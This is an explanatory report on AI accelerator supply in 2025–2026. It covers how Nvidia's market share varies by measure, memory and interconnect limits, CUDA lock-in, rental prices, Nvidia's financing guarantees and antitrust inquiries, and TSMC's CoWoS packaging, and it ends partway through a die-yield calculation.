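# AI chip supply: Nvidia's dominance, its rivals and the limits on production

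## What AI chips are, how they are made and how market shares are measured

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. AMD sells competing GPUs, Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei supplies a large part of the Chinese market. All of these companies except Huawei, which US export controls have cut off, rely on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and on memory from three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Output has not kept up with demand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips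 than they can get.

Defensible estimates of Nvidia's share of AI chip supply in 2025 range from about half to more than nine-tenths, depending on what is counted. They differ partly because of what the chips do and partly because of who pays whom for them.

### What an accelerator does

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights or parameters, in large tables (matrices). To process text, the computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. Each multiplication consists of a vast number of small multiply-and-add steps, most of which are independent, so a chip can carry out many at once. An ordinary processor has relatively few, powerful cores for varied work, while an accelerator gives most of its area to thousands of simple arithmetic units that run in parallel. Designers have also gained speed by using shorter, less precise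 numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the chip's throughput, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

The arithmetic units have to wait if numbers reach them too slowly. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the weights in use from memory. The notes *Memory-Bound Inference* use Llama 2 7B, a small model Meta released in 2023, as an example. Its 7 billion weights take up two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes in total. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the weights once takes at least 4.2 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 238 tokens a second. While it does this, the chip uses well under 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

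Operators batch many users' requests together so that each weight the chip reads from memory serves all of them. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* explains that at small batch sizes the chip performs only one or two operations per byte read, although it is designed for 200 to 300. This mismatch has grown. By Wing VC's figures, low-precision arithmetic speed rose at least 56-fold from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to its new Rubin generation, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) rose 11-fold. This is why accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor.

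Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so engineers split them across many. These chips must continually exchange intermediate results, and a slow link holds them all up. Nvidia's NVL72 rack uses very fast connections to join 72 GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. A forum post on SemiWiki, which summarises tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that such racks reached up to roughly 100 times the throughput of an H100 system when each user was to get answers quickly. The advantage shrinks for very small batches that fit on eight GPUs anyway. A Blackwell chip has only two to three times the H100's raw speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so most of a 100-fold gain must come from something other than raw arithmetic speed.

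Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference, which place different demands on memory and the links between chips. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of data in large batches and adjusting the model's weights after each one. The large batches keep the arithmetic units busy, but the chips, often tens of thousands of them, must repeatedly combine their results over these links. Inference runs the finished model for users, and its speed is usually limited by the time spent waiting for data from memory.

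GPUs and custom accelerators can each do both jobs. A GPU is a programmable chip that Nvidia or AMD sells on the open market. A custom accelerator, such as Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) or Amazon's Trainium, is a chip that a large user of computing designs for its own needs, so it can leave out features that its owner does not require. The distinction has started to become less clear, since the AI company Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright in 2026.

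### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, a flagship GPU of its Blackwell generation. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files describing the physical layout, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders.

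The files go to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the foundry for the B200 and nearly every other leading accelerator. It builds the circuits on wafers, discs of silicon typically 300 millimetres across, and cuts each wafer into separate chips called dies. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but it is investing heavily in Arizona and also building in Japan and Germany.

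Meanwhile, a memory company makes the HBM, the most expensive component of an accelerator, and ships it to TSMC. TSMC mounts the processor dies (a B200 has two) and the memory stacks on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. In a breakdown of component costs, Epoch AI estimated that one B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000.

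Companies such as Dell and Supermicro mount the packaged accelerators in servers with ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment, though Nvidia also sells some complete servers. Most Blackwell GPUs go into NVL72 racks. The cloud companies and other buyers then install the racks in data centres, where each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load and the site needs about twice the combined power rating of its chips. The hardware can take weeks or months after delivery to start work. Because every accelerator has to go through all of these stages, total output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage.

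### Adding up different chips

A count of chips treats a GPU from 2020 and one from 2026 as equals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimates and the main source for market shares in this field, therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents. The calculation is short:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

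Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than an H100. Epoch AI's tables list an estimated 147,645 A100s from early 2022 as 46,554 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third of an H100 each.

The H100-equivalent compares chips only by their peak arithmetic speed, taken from specification sheets. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, counts as about one H100-equivalent, yet it can be over 40% faster on tasks limited by memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with 80 and 3.35 for the H100. The unit also ignores the links between chips and how heavily each chip is used, so a chip that spends most of the day waiting for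 data counts the same as a busy one. Epoch AI notes that the conversions are most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic before bandwidth.

The error can be large for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw arithmetic. Li applied the index to chip sales and reported, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. H100-equivalents remain the best common unit for comparing designers, if only because no other unit has data for so many chips, but they are a rather poor measure of how many users a given stock of chips can serve.

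Market shares are also uncertain because most companies do not disclose how many chips they ship. Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and sometimes the size of known data centres. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Revisions can be large. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%, and in March, after Amazon disclosed volumes, it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Its figures for Nvidia are the most certain because Nvidia discloses the most.

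### Why Nvidia's share is a half, two-thirds or nine-tenths

By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips are more powerful than the average, so its share of computing capacity was higher, at just over 66% in Epoch AI's estimate. Google came second, with TPUs amounting to almost 4 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), or a little under a fifth of the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. AMD, Amazon and Huawei accounted for most of the remaining 15% or so. The count excludes chips made by Microsoft and Meta, which produce far fewer.

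Nvidia's share is much larger when measured by revenue than by computing power. The price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's profit, whereas Amazon makes Trainium chips for its own data centres, so they have a cost but no sale price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate of about $4,000 for a Trainium2, against more than $20,000 for an H100, which does one and a half times the arithmetic. Trainium2 capacity equivalent to one H100 therefore costs Amazon around $6,000. The same capacity adds more than $20,000 to Nvidia's revenue if the customer buys an H100. It adds roughly $13,000 to $17,000 if the customer buys Blackwell GPUs, which have a higher price but do between two and three times the arithmetic of an H100. Measured in dollars, a unit of computing power from an H100 therefore counts more than three times as much as one from a Trainium2, and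 a unit from Blackwell counts between two and three times as much.

By a rough calculation, Nvidia's share is about 83% if Google's and Amazon's custom accelerators are counted, and 96% if they are left out because nobody sold them on the open market. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, without networking, was about $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. AMD's accelerators brought in about $4.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, taking the middle of the range that You and colleagues give. Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in the whole of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and all 1.4 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at $4,000 each come to $5.6 billion. The 83% figure understates Nvidia's share, because it compares nine months of Nvidia's sales with a full year or more of Google's and Amazon's spending.

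| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Chips shipped up to the end of 2025 | about 50% |
| Computing capacity shipped up to the end of 2025 | just over 66% |
| Spending on accelerators in 2025, including Google's and Amazon's own | about 83% |
| Revenue from GPUs in 2025, Nvidia and AMD only | about 96% |

The often-quoted figure of "about 90%" for Nvidia falls between the two rows measured in money. It is most likely a share of revenue, since Nvidia's shares of chips and computing capacity are not close to it. Revenue shares also depend on whether they include networking equipment, as some do. Such equipment made up 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in recent years. Revenue tables list TPUs under Broadcom's name. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026,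 but that sum also includes networking chips and custom accelerators for other customers.

*Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 13 November 2026) gives Nvidia about "three-fifths of AI computing power", which is plainly a share of capacity. That is some six points below Epoch AI's 66%, a difference well within the error of these estimates, though there may also have been a real shift during 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters to 2 million H100-equivalents (about 800,000 chips), according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This was equal to half the entire stock of TPU capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia was between generations and had not recognised any sales of Rubin chips in its accounts up to July.

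Such a shift appears in the latest quarter's sales well before it appears in the cumulative total. The total soon follows, though, because Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so recent shipments soon outweigh all earlier ones. Epoch AI updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, but its overview from the same month still uses the shares for the end of 2025, which remain the safest figures for comparing all the designers.

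Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then, assuming that installation takes one quarter.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, tracks who owns AI chips rather than who designs them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the total, because it buys Nvidia GPUs in addition to using its own TPUs. Nvidia supplied most of the other four companies' capacity.

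Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers. That estimate left out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or perhaps a third of all the computing power in China. A newer database uses customs records to track chips by country instead of by owner. It shows that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

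Other companies use much of the computing hardware that the hyperscalers own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud providers, and the database lists rented chips under the cloud company. The 71% share therefore reflects who decides where the hardware goes, and is only a rough guide to who trains models on it. The same five companies also accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026.

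## Nvidia: why demand exceeds supply and why buyers stay

Nvidia started in 1993 as a designer of graphics chips for video games, and in 2021 it still earned more from games than from data centres. In the three months to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in about 93% of its revenue, as Blackwood reports in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). Since 2023, customers have usually wanted more of its accelerators than it could deliver, and most have kept buying from it although alternatives exist.

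### Why production lags behind demand

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, cloud companies and start-ups ordered chips, largely to train their own models, in greater numbers than the supply chain had planned to build. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next quarter. By the quarter to October 2026 it was $107.6 billion, 25 times the level of early 2023.

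Training alone would probably not have sustained that growth. A developer trains a model once but runs it every time someone uses it, so inference grows with the number of users and how much each one asks of it. Agents increase use per person because each step of a task is another call to the model. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, its finance chief and then also interim chief executive, said agents accounted for about 80% of all tokens, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call. She also said weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, had grown 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in the last three months.

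Token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, and Kress argued that the lower prices drove the extra use. The arithmetic supports her up to a point, since spending would have risen by 40% over the last three months even if the whole price cut had come in that period (0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4). But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and some of the price cut must reflect models and chips that need less hardware per token. Demand for chips has therefore grown much more slowly than the number of tokens.

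Production cannot grow as fast as demand. Nvidia has to order wafers, memory and packaging many months before it can sell a finished accelerator, and its suppliers need years to build a new plant. Its shipments in a given quarter therefore depend on forecasts that it and its suppliers made a year or more earlier. If demand doubles in a year but the suppliers had prepared for growth of 50%, they can fill only three-quarters of the orders, and the rest carry over to the following year.

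NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives revenue of $57 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% on the year before. But the cloud companies had sold all their capacity by then, and VectorShift's summary of the call lists power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as the limits. Twelve months later Nvidia's revenue had doubled, and Kress said that every hyperscaler and specialised AI cloud it supplied was still running its Nvidia hardware at full capacity.

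Nvidia could raise prices until demand fell to match supply. It has not gone that far, presumably because even higher prices would push its largest customers to rely more on their own chips. Instead it rations chips, which leaves part of their scarcity value with the buyers who get them. Rental prices are therefore a better measure of the shortage than Nvidia's own prices.

### The October quarter and the margin

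| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating income | $36.0 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |

These figures come from Nvidia's results release of 17 November 2026. Analysts had expected revenue of about $109 billion for the latest quarter (Oreskovic, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, 2026). Nvidia forecast $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the following quarter and raised its forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70% to about 75%.

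Gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after the direct cost of making it. It converts into a ratio of price to cost:

price ÷ cost = 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.748) ≈ 3.97

Nvidia therefore earns about $3.97 in revenue for each dollar it spends on production. In the quarter, it spent roughly $29 billion making products that it sold for $115.8 billion. Research, sales and administration took another $9.2 billion, which left 67 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating income. The $3.97 is an average across everything Nvidia sells, including networking equipment and complete racks full of bought-in parts. The figure is likely to be higher for a bare chip. Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400 to produce a B200 and Huang's price of $30,000 to $40,000 imply revenue of about $4.70 to $6.30 per dollar of production cost.

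Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and to recover to 72–73% in the following fiscal year. If prices stayed the same, a drop of about three points would mean that the cost of a given product had risen by about 13%. Part of the drop comes from the usual expense of starting up a new generation, and part from more expensive memory. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the coming fiscal year. Kress said that she was confident about pricing but did not rule out adjusting it to the competition. Even at a 71% margin, Nvidia would charge $3.45 for each dollar of cost, so a rival willing to accept a thinner margin has plenty of room to undercut it.

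### What rental prices show

On the November call Kress reported rising rental prices for Nvidia's GPUs, although hardware of this kind normally loses rental value as faster models arrive. Customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs, the generation of the H100, at up to twice the original price, and the rental price of the B300, a later Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. 王 and 谭 (2026) give the same figures in *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, their report on the call. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI, has signed contracts for the even older A100 that run into 2029, nine years after the chips were deployed.

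Kress has an obvious interest in the claim, since a chip that holds its value is easier to sell and to borrow against, and "up to twice" describes the best renewals, not the typical one. Price trackers independent of Nvidia also show prices rising. 证券时报's *英伟达算力芯片长期合约面临价格回落 虚实几何？*, published on 2 December 2026, cites the comparison site GetDeploying, where B300 prices had risen 80% since December 2025 and H100 prices 32%.

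The same article gives the best evidence that the shortage may be easing. It cites press reports that quotes for multi-year rentals of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% over the preceding weeks. A 40% cut in a price that had risen by 60% would more than cancel the rise (1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96). Short-term prices moved much less. On the rental exchange Ornn, the B300's rental price fell by nearly 11% in a month and then recovered somewhat, the B200's fell by about 2%, and the older H200's rose by almost 8% to $6.70 an hour. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that large clusters for training were still getting more expensive.

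Analysts cited by 证券时报 suspect that some high-end servers have piled up and that smaller cloud companies, short of funding, are offering discounts to keep cash coming in. If they are right, prices have weakened more because of particular sellers' troubles than because of weaker demand for computing, but a few weeks of quotes are not enough evidence to tell. The safest reading as of early December 2026 is that rental prices were still far higher than a year earlier, and that the steep rise in the price of the newest chips had stopped, at least for smaller buyers.

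### CUDA and the cost of moving software

Nvidia sells everything it can make because AI chips are scarce. Buyers also wait for its chips when a competitor's may be cheaper, and the usual explanation is CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its GPUs.

CUDA has several layers. At the bottom, a compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for the GPU. Libraries above it provide ready-made routines for common operations, such as multiplying matrices or combining results across many chips. Nvidia's engineers have tuned these routines for each generation of GPU. Most AI developers never use either layer directly. They write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that calls the libraries for them. In principle, PyTorch can call another company's libraries instead, and a simple model will often run on an AMD GPU with few changes.

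Complex software is harder to move to another company's chips. Large developers write their own kernels, small programs that perform one operation as fast as a particular chip allows, and a kernel tuned to one chip's memory layout may run slowly on another or not at all. Engineers then have to rewrite it, check that the results still agree, and learn new tools for finding faults across thousands of chips. Meanwhile, the new hardware earns little. Nvidia's licence also forbids users to decompile the output of its CUDA tools to translate it for other companies' chips.

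CUDA ties small buyers to Nvidia more tightly than large ones. A company that spends $10 billion on accelerators can pay a few hundred engineers to move its software and recover the expense from a modest discount on the hardware. A hospital or small software firm renting eight GPUs could not recover that expense. The largest users have already moved a good deal of work: Google trains its own models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. For them CUDA has become an inconvenience, and the custom accelerators' shares of capacity reflect this.

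Smaller customers matter to Nvidia more than its reputation for supplying a few giants suggests. In the October quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60 billion of its data-centre revenue and all other customers for $47 billion. Some of those others are also large, including the specialised AI clouds and the frontier labs that have begun to build their own data centres. But the AI clouds rent to thousands of firms that expect CUDA to work, so they have to stock Nvidia's chips. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, which Kress says serves more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies. The purchase would bring Nvidia closer to the users who are most tied to CUDA.

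Nvidia also appears to think that its software could earn more. Sozinov reports in *Nvidia discusses $2,000-per-GPU annual fee for running AI agents* that the company was considering such a fee, though the price and timing were still unclear. On a chip that costs $30,000 to $40,000, a $2,000 fee would add 5–7% of the purchase price every year. Nvidia's interest in charging it suggests that the company doesn't expect customers to leave at the first opportunity.

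AI coding tools may make it easier for buyers to leave Nvidia. Porting software to a rival's chips suits these tools unusually well, because a model can check its version's output against the original program, time it, and keep trying until it passes. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tested language models on writing GPU kernels for 250 tasks, and the best models matched the speed of standard PyTorch in fewer than a fifth of them. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so those results are best treated as a lower bound on what they can do now. In January 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had converted a CUDA program to ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, in about half an hour.

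A single converted program is still far from a production system that has to run for months on tens of thousands of chips, where failures are rare, hard to reproduce and expensive. The same tools also help Nvidia's engineers tune CUDA and its customers write more code for it. On balance they probably weaken CUDA's position, because they cut costs most at firms without specialist programmers, where converting code used to be prohibitively expensive. Nvidia's sales show little sign of this yet, but a shortage would hide it, because as long as every accelerator finds a buyer, Nvidia can replace a customer who moves to AMD with the next one in the queue.

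### Racks that work as one machine

Nvidia's second advantage, the NVLink connections inside its NVL72 racks, has grown as models have become too large for a single chip. Blackwood points out that networking bandwidth, memory, power, cooling and software increasingly determine how much useful work an installation does, so a rival needs a whole system, not just a good processor.

Fast installation has also become part of what Nvidia sells. According to Kress, the hyperscalers had racks of the new Vera Rubin generation running in about a month, half the time that the previous generation took. In October 2026 Nvidia presented a scheme in which partners assemble and test the equipment inside containers at the factory. Nvidia forecasts that, at best, this will cut the work on site from six months to 14 days where power, cooling and network connections are ready.

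A deal with Cerebras suggests that Nvidia's lead in systems is still considerable. Cerebras makes processors the size of an entire wafer and had built its business as an alternative to GPUs. Under the agreement, Nvidia's racks process the prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic, and Cerebras's machines generate the answer, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Dynamo software divides the work between them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA and Cerebras Strike a Multiyear Deal to Power Agentic AI Inference* (2026) adds that Cerebras plans to adopt NVLink Fusion, the version of its links that Nvidia offers for other companies' chips. The deal could also mean that Nvidia's own racks are not the best machines for generating answers very quickly.

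Other companies can also build fast links. Google has connected its TPUs into large clusters for years, using a network it designed. Nvidia's networking advantage is therefore smallest over Google, the only competitor whose computing capacity comes anywhere near Nvidia's, and greatest over companies that sell individual chips or are only starting to sell racks.

### A new generation every year

Nvidia used to release a new data-centre generation about every two years and now aims to release a new product every year. Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028. Because chips take so long to design and bring into production, a competitor that sets out to beat Nvidia's current product will face the next one, or the one after it, by the time its own chip is ready.

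Nvidia has kept to its schedule so far. Vera Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, more than a sixth of data-centre revenue, and Kress called it the fastest start of any Nvidia product. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius already had racks in operation. Each changeover raises expenses at first, and in a normal market it would also make last year's chips hard for Nvidia's customers to rent out. The shortage has so far prevented that. If rentals of older chips fell sharply, the arrival of a new generation every year would give buyers a reason to delay purchases.

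Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since its founding, resigned on 12 November 2026. Kress said that customers and suppliers were "all 100% behind us" (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). Neither the product schedule nor the supply agreements changed. The board ruled out bringing Huang back, though 证券时报 described him on 2 December as reinstated.

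### Capacity reserved in advance

Nvidia's supply commitments, the parts and manufacturing capacity it has promised to buy from suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The $111 billion increase is almost as large as the quarter's revenue, and most of it is for memory over several years. At the October quarter's rate of spending on production, $390 billion would last about 13 quarters, though it will run out much sooner if output grows as planned. Kress said the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Nvidia has also added suppliers of packaging and of the substrates that packaged chips sit on.

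This is the hardest of Nvidia's four advantages to copy while the shortage lasts. Even with an excellent design and willing customers, a competitor can ship only as many chips as its secured wafers, memory and packaging allow, and suppliers prefer a buyer who can promise tens of billions of dollars years ahead. Nvidia, with operating income of $77.5 billion a quarter, can make such promises on a scale that AMD cannot. Google and Amazon also have the money to make large commitments, and TPU shipments doubled within one quarter of 2026, which shows that Nvidia has not secured all the supply.

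The commitments also require Nvidia to pay whether or not customers still want the chips, so a fall in demand would leave it with parts it could not use. This gives it a strong reason to make sure its customers can keep buying.

### Does Nvidia tie up its buyers?

Critics say that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in the same announcement Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Nvidia systems from Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia has also guaranteed some of its customers' contracts, and these guarantees came to $118 billion in the October quarter. Shilov puts Nvidia's total obligations at $540 billion, including the guarantees, supply commitments and other promises to customers.

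Almost nine-tenths of the guarantees, up to $105 billion, are for one site, a nine-building campus that SB Energy plans in Ohio. It will provide OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts under 20-year leases. Lenders and landlords might hesitate to rely on a young company's rent for 20 years, so Nvidia has taken on much of the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay. 王 and 谭 explain that each building's guarantee starts when the building is complete and ready for use, the first in the fiscal year to January 2029, and that Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

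Nvidia offers smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, a different arrangement, which Fortune (2026) describes as a guarantee to pay for a minimum portion of a data centre. CoreWeave disclosed an early example in September 2025, an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion that obliges Nvidia until April 2032 to buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to others. Neoclouds can borrow more cheaply with such a guarantee, and they spend much of the money on Nvidia's GPUs.

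The objection has two parts, and the evidence for each differs. The first is that circular financing makes demand look larger than it is. Kress's figures limit how much of the demand this could explain. She expects the leading frontier labs to contribute about 15% of data-centre revenue this year, and in August she said that AI labs would make up about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. Most sales therefore go to companies that pay from their own income or borrowing. But these figures understate Nvidia's dependence on the labs, because the hyperscalers buy many of their GPUs to rent to them. Cloud companies' order books had reached $2.5 trillion by November, up from $2 trillion three months before, and if one large lab failed to pay, the loss would reach Nvidia through several customers at once. Still, full data centres and rising rentals would be hard to explain if the demand were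 not real.

Kress defends the investments as profitable in themselves. In August she told investors that "our risk is limited" and that Nvidia could redirect the hardware if a partner needed less than planned. That holds if one partner runs into difficulty during a shortage, but redirecting the hardware would help much less in a general downturn, when nobody else would want it either.

The other part of the objection is that when chips are scarce, Nvidia can reward loyal buyers and punish those who buy elsewhere by deciding who gets chips first. Nvidia replies that it charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those whose buildings can take the equipment and whose funding is in place. For some customers without an investment-grade credit rating, it also asks whether users have committed to rent the computing capacity once it is built.

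Uniform pricing answers only part of this charge, since in a shortage an earlier delivery date can be worth more than a discount. Kress estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre earns nearly $50 billion a year, so opening a quarter earlier brings in more than $10 billion. A seller that controls delivery dates can therefore do a customer a large favour without changing its prices. The test of readiness is sensible, because a GPU in a warehouse is of no use to anyone, but Nvidia can affect who passes it. A neocloud may pass the test on funding because Nvidia has guaranteed its contracts.

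It is unclear whether Nvidia has used this power against disloyal buyers. Google, its largest competitor by computing capacity, and Microsoft, which also designs accelerators, were among the first to run Vera Rubin racks, which suggests that Nvidia does not punish every company that builds a rival chip. This is weaker evidence about how it treats smaller customers, who lack Google's purchasing power and alternatives and would have the most to lose by complaining.

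### Antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities in several countries have asked about the same practices. Nvidia's annual reports disclose requests for information about its GPU sales, supply allocation and agreements with AI model developers. By the end of 2025, none of the inquiries in the United States, the European Union or China had led to a fine or a court case over its AI chips.

The US Department of Justice took responsibility for examining Nvidia in June 2024, while the Federal Trade Commission took Microsoft and OpenAI. According to press reports that September, officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Bloomberg reported that the department had sent subpoenas, but Nvidia said it had not received one. A newer worry is that Nvidia can absorb competitors without a formal takeover. In December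 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, which designs inference chips, and hired its founder in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Such deals can escape the review that an ordinary merger would face.

The European Commission examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among GPUs, and cleared it without conditions in December 2024. France's competition authority has gone further, searching Nvidia's French offices in September 2023. In its June 2024 report on generative AI, the authority raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

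China's case is the most advanced and has the least to do with CUDA or allocation. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the Chinese regulator attached conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and in September 2025 announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. By then, American export controls had barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and the two governments were negotiating over trade. Chinese law allows fines of 1–10% of a company's annual sales for such violations.

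## TSMC: the factories that nearly all designers share

Nvidia reserves capacity at TSMC years ahead, and Apple, Google, Amazon and AMD need the same factories. TSMC's capacity is scarce both for wafers made on its most advanced processes (3 nm and 2 nm) and for CoWoS, its form of advanced packaging. An accelerator made on these processes needs both.

Names like "3 nm" and "2 nm" once referred to the size of part of a transistor. They now label successive generations, each of which fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm accounted for 8% of its wafer revenue and 3 nm for 33%, according to the Chinese transcript of the October earnings call in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

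### CoWoS step by step

A stack of high-bandwidth memory exchanges data with the processor over a thousand or more parallel lines. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that fine, so the processor and memory sit on a base that can. CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of bases, called interposers, with several layers of very fine wiring. In the original version the base is a sheet of silicon with copper connections running through it. For the largest packages TSMC uses a moulded layer with small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies meet.
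2. It tests the finished processor dies and picks out the good ones. The memory maker delivers tested HBM stacks.
3. Machines place the processors and memory stacks on the base wafer and solder them to it through thousands of microscopic bumps.
4. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, encases the dies and grinds the surface flat.
5. It finishes the underside of the wafer, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
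6. It solders each module to a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that connects the package to power and to the rest of the server, and tests the result.

Mistakes cost more in later steps, because a bad joint in the third step can ruin good processors and several memory stacks at once. The materials also expand at different rates when heated, so large packages tend to warp. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the April 2026 call that this mechanical stress was a very tough challenge.

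### How many chips come out of a wafer

A standard formula estimates how many whole dies fit on a round wafer:

N ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's, on a 300 mm wafer:

N ≈ 70,686/814 − 942/40.3 ≈ 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

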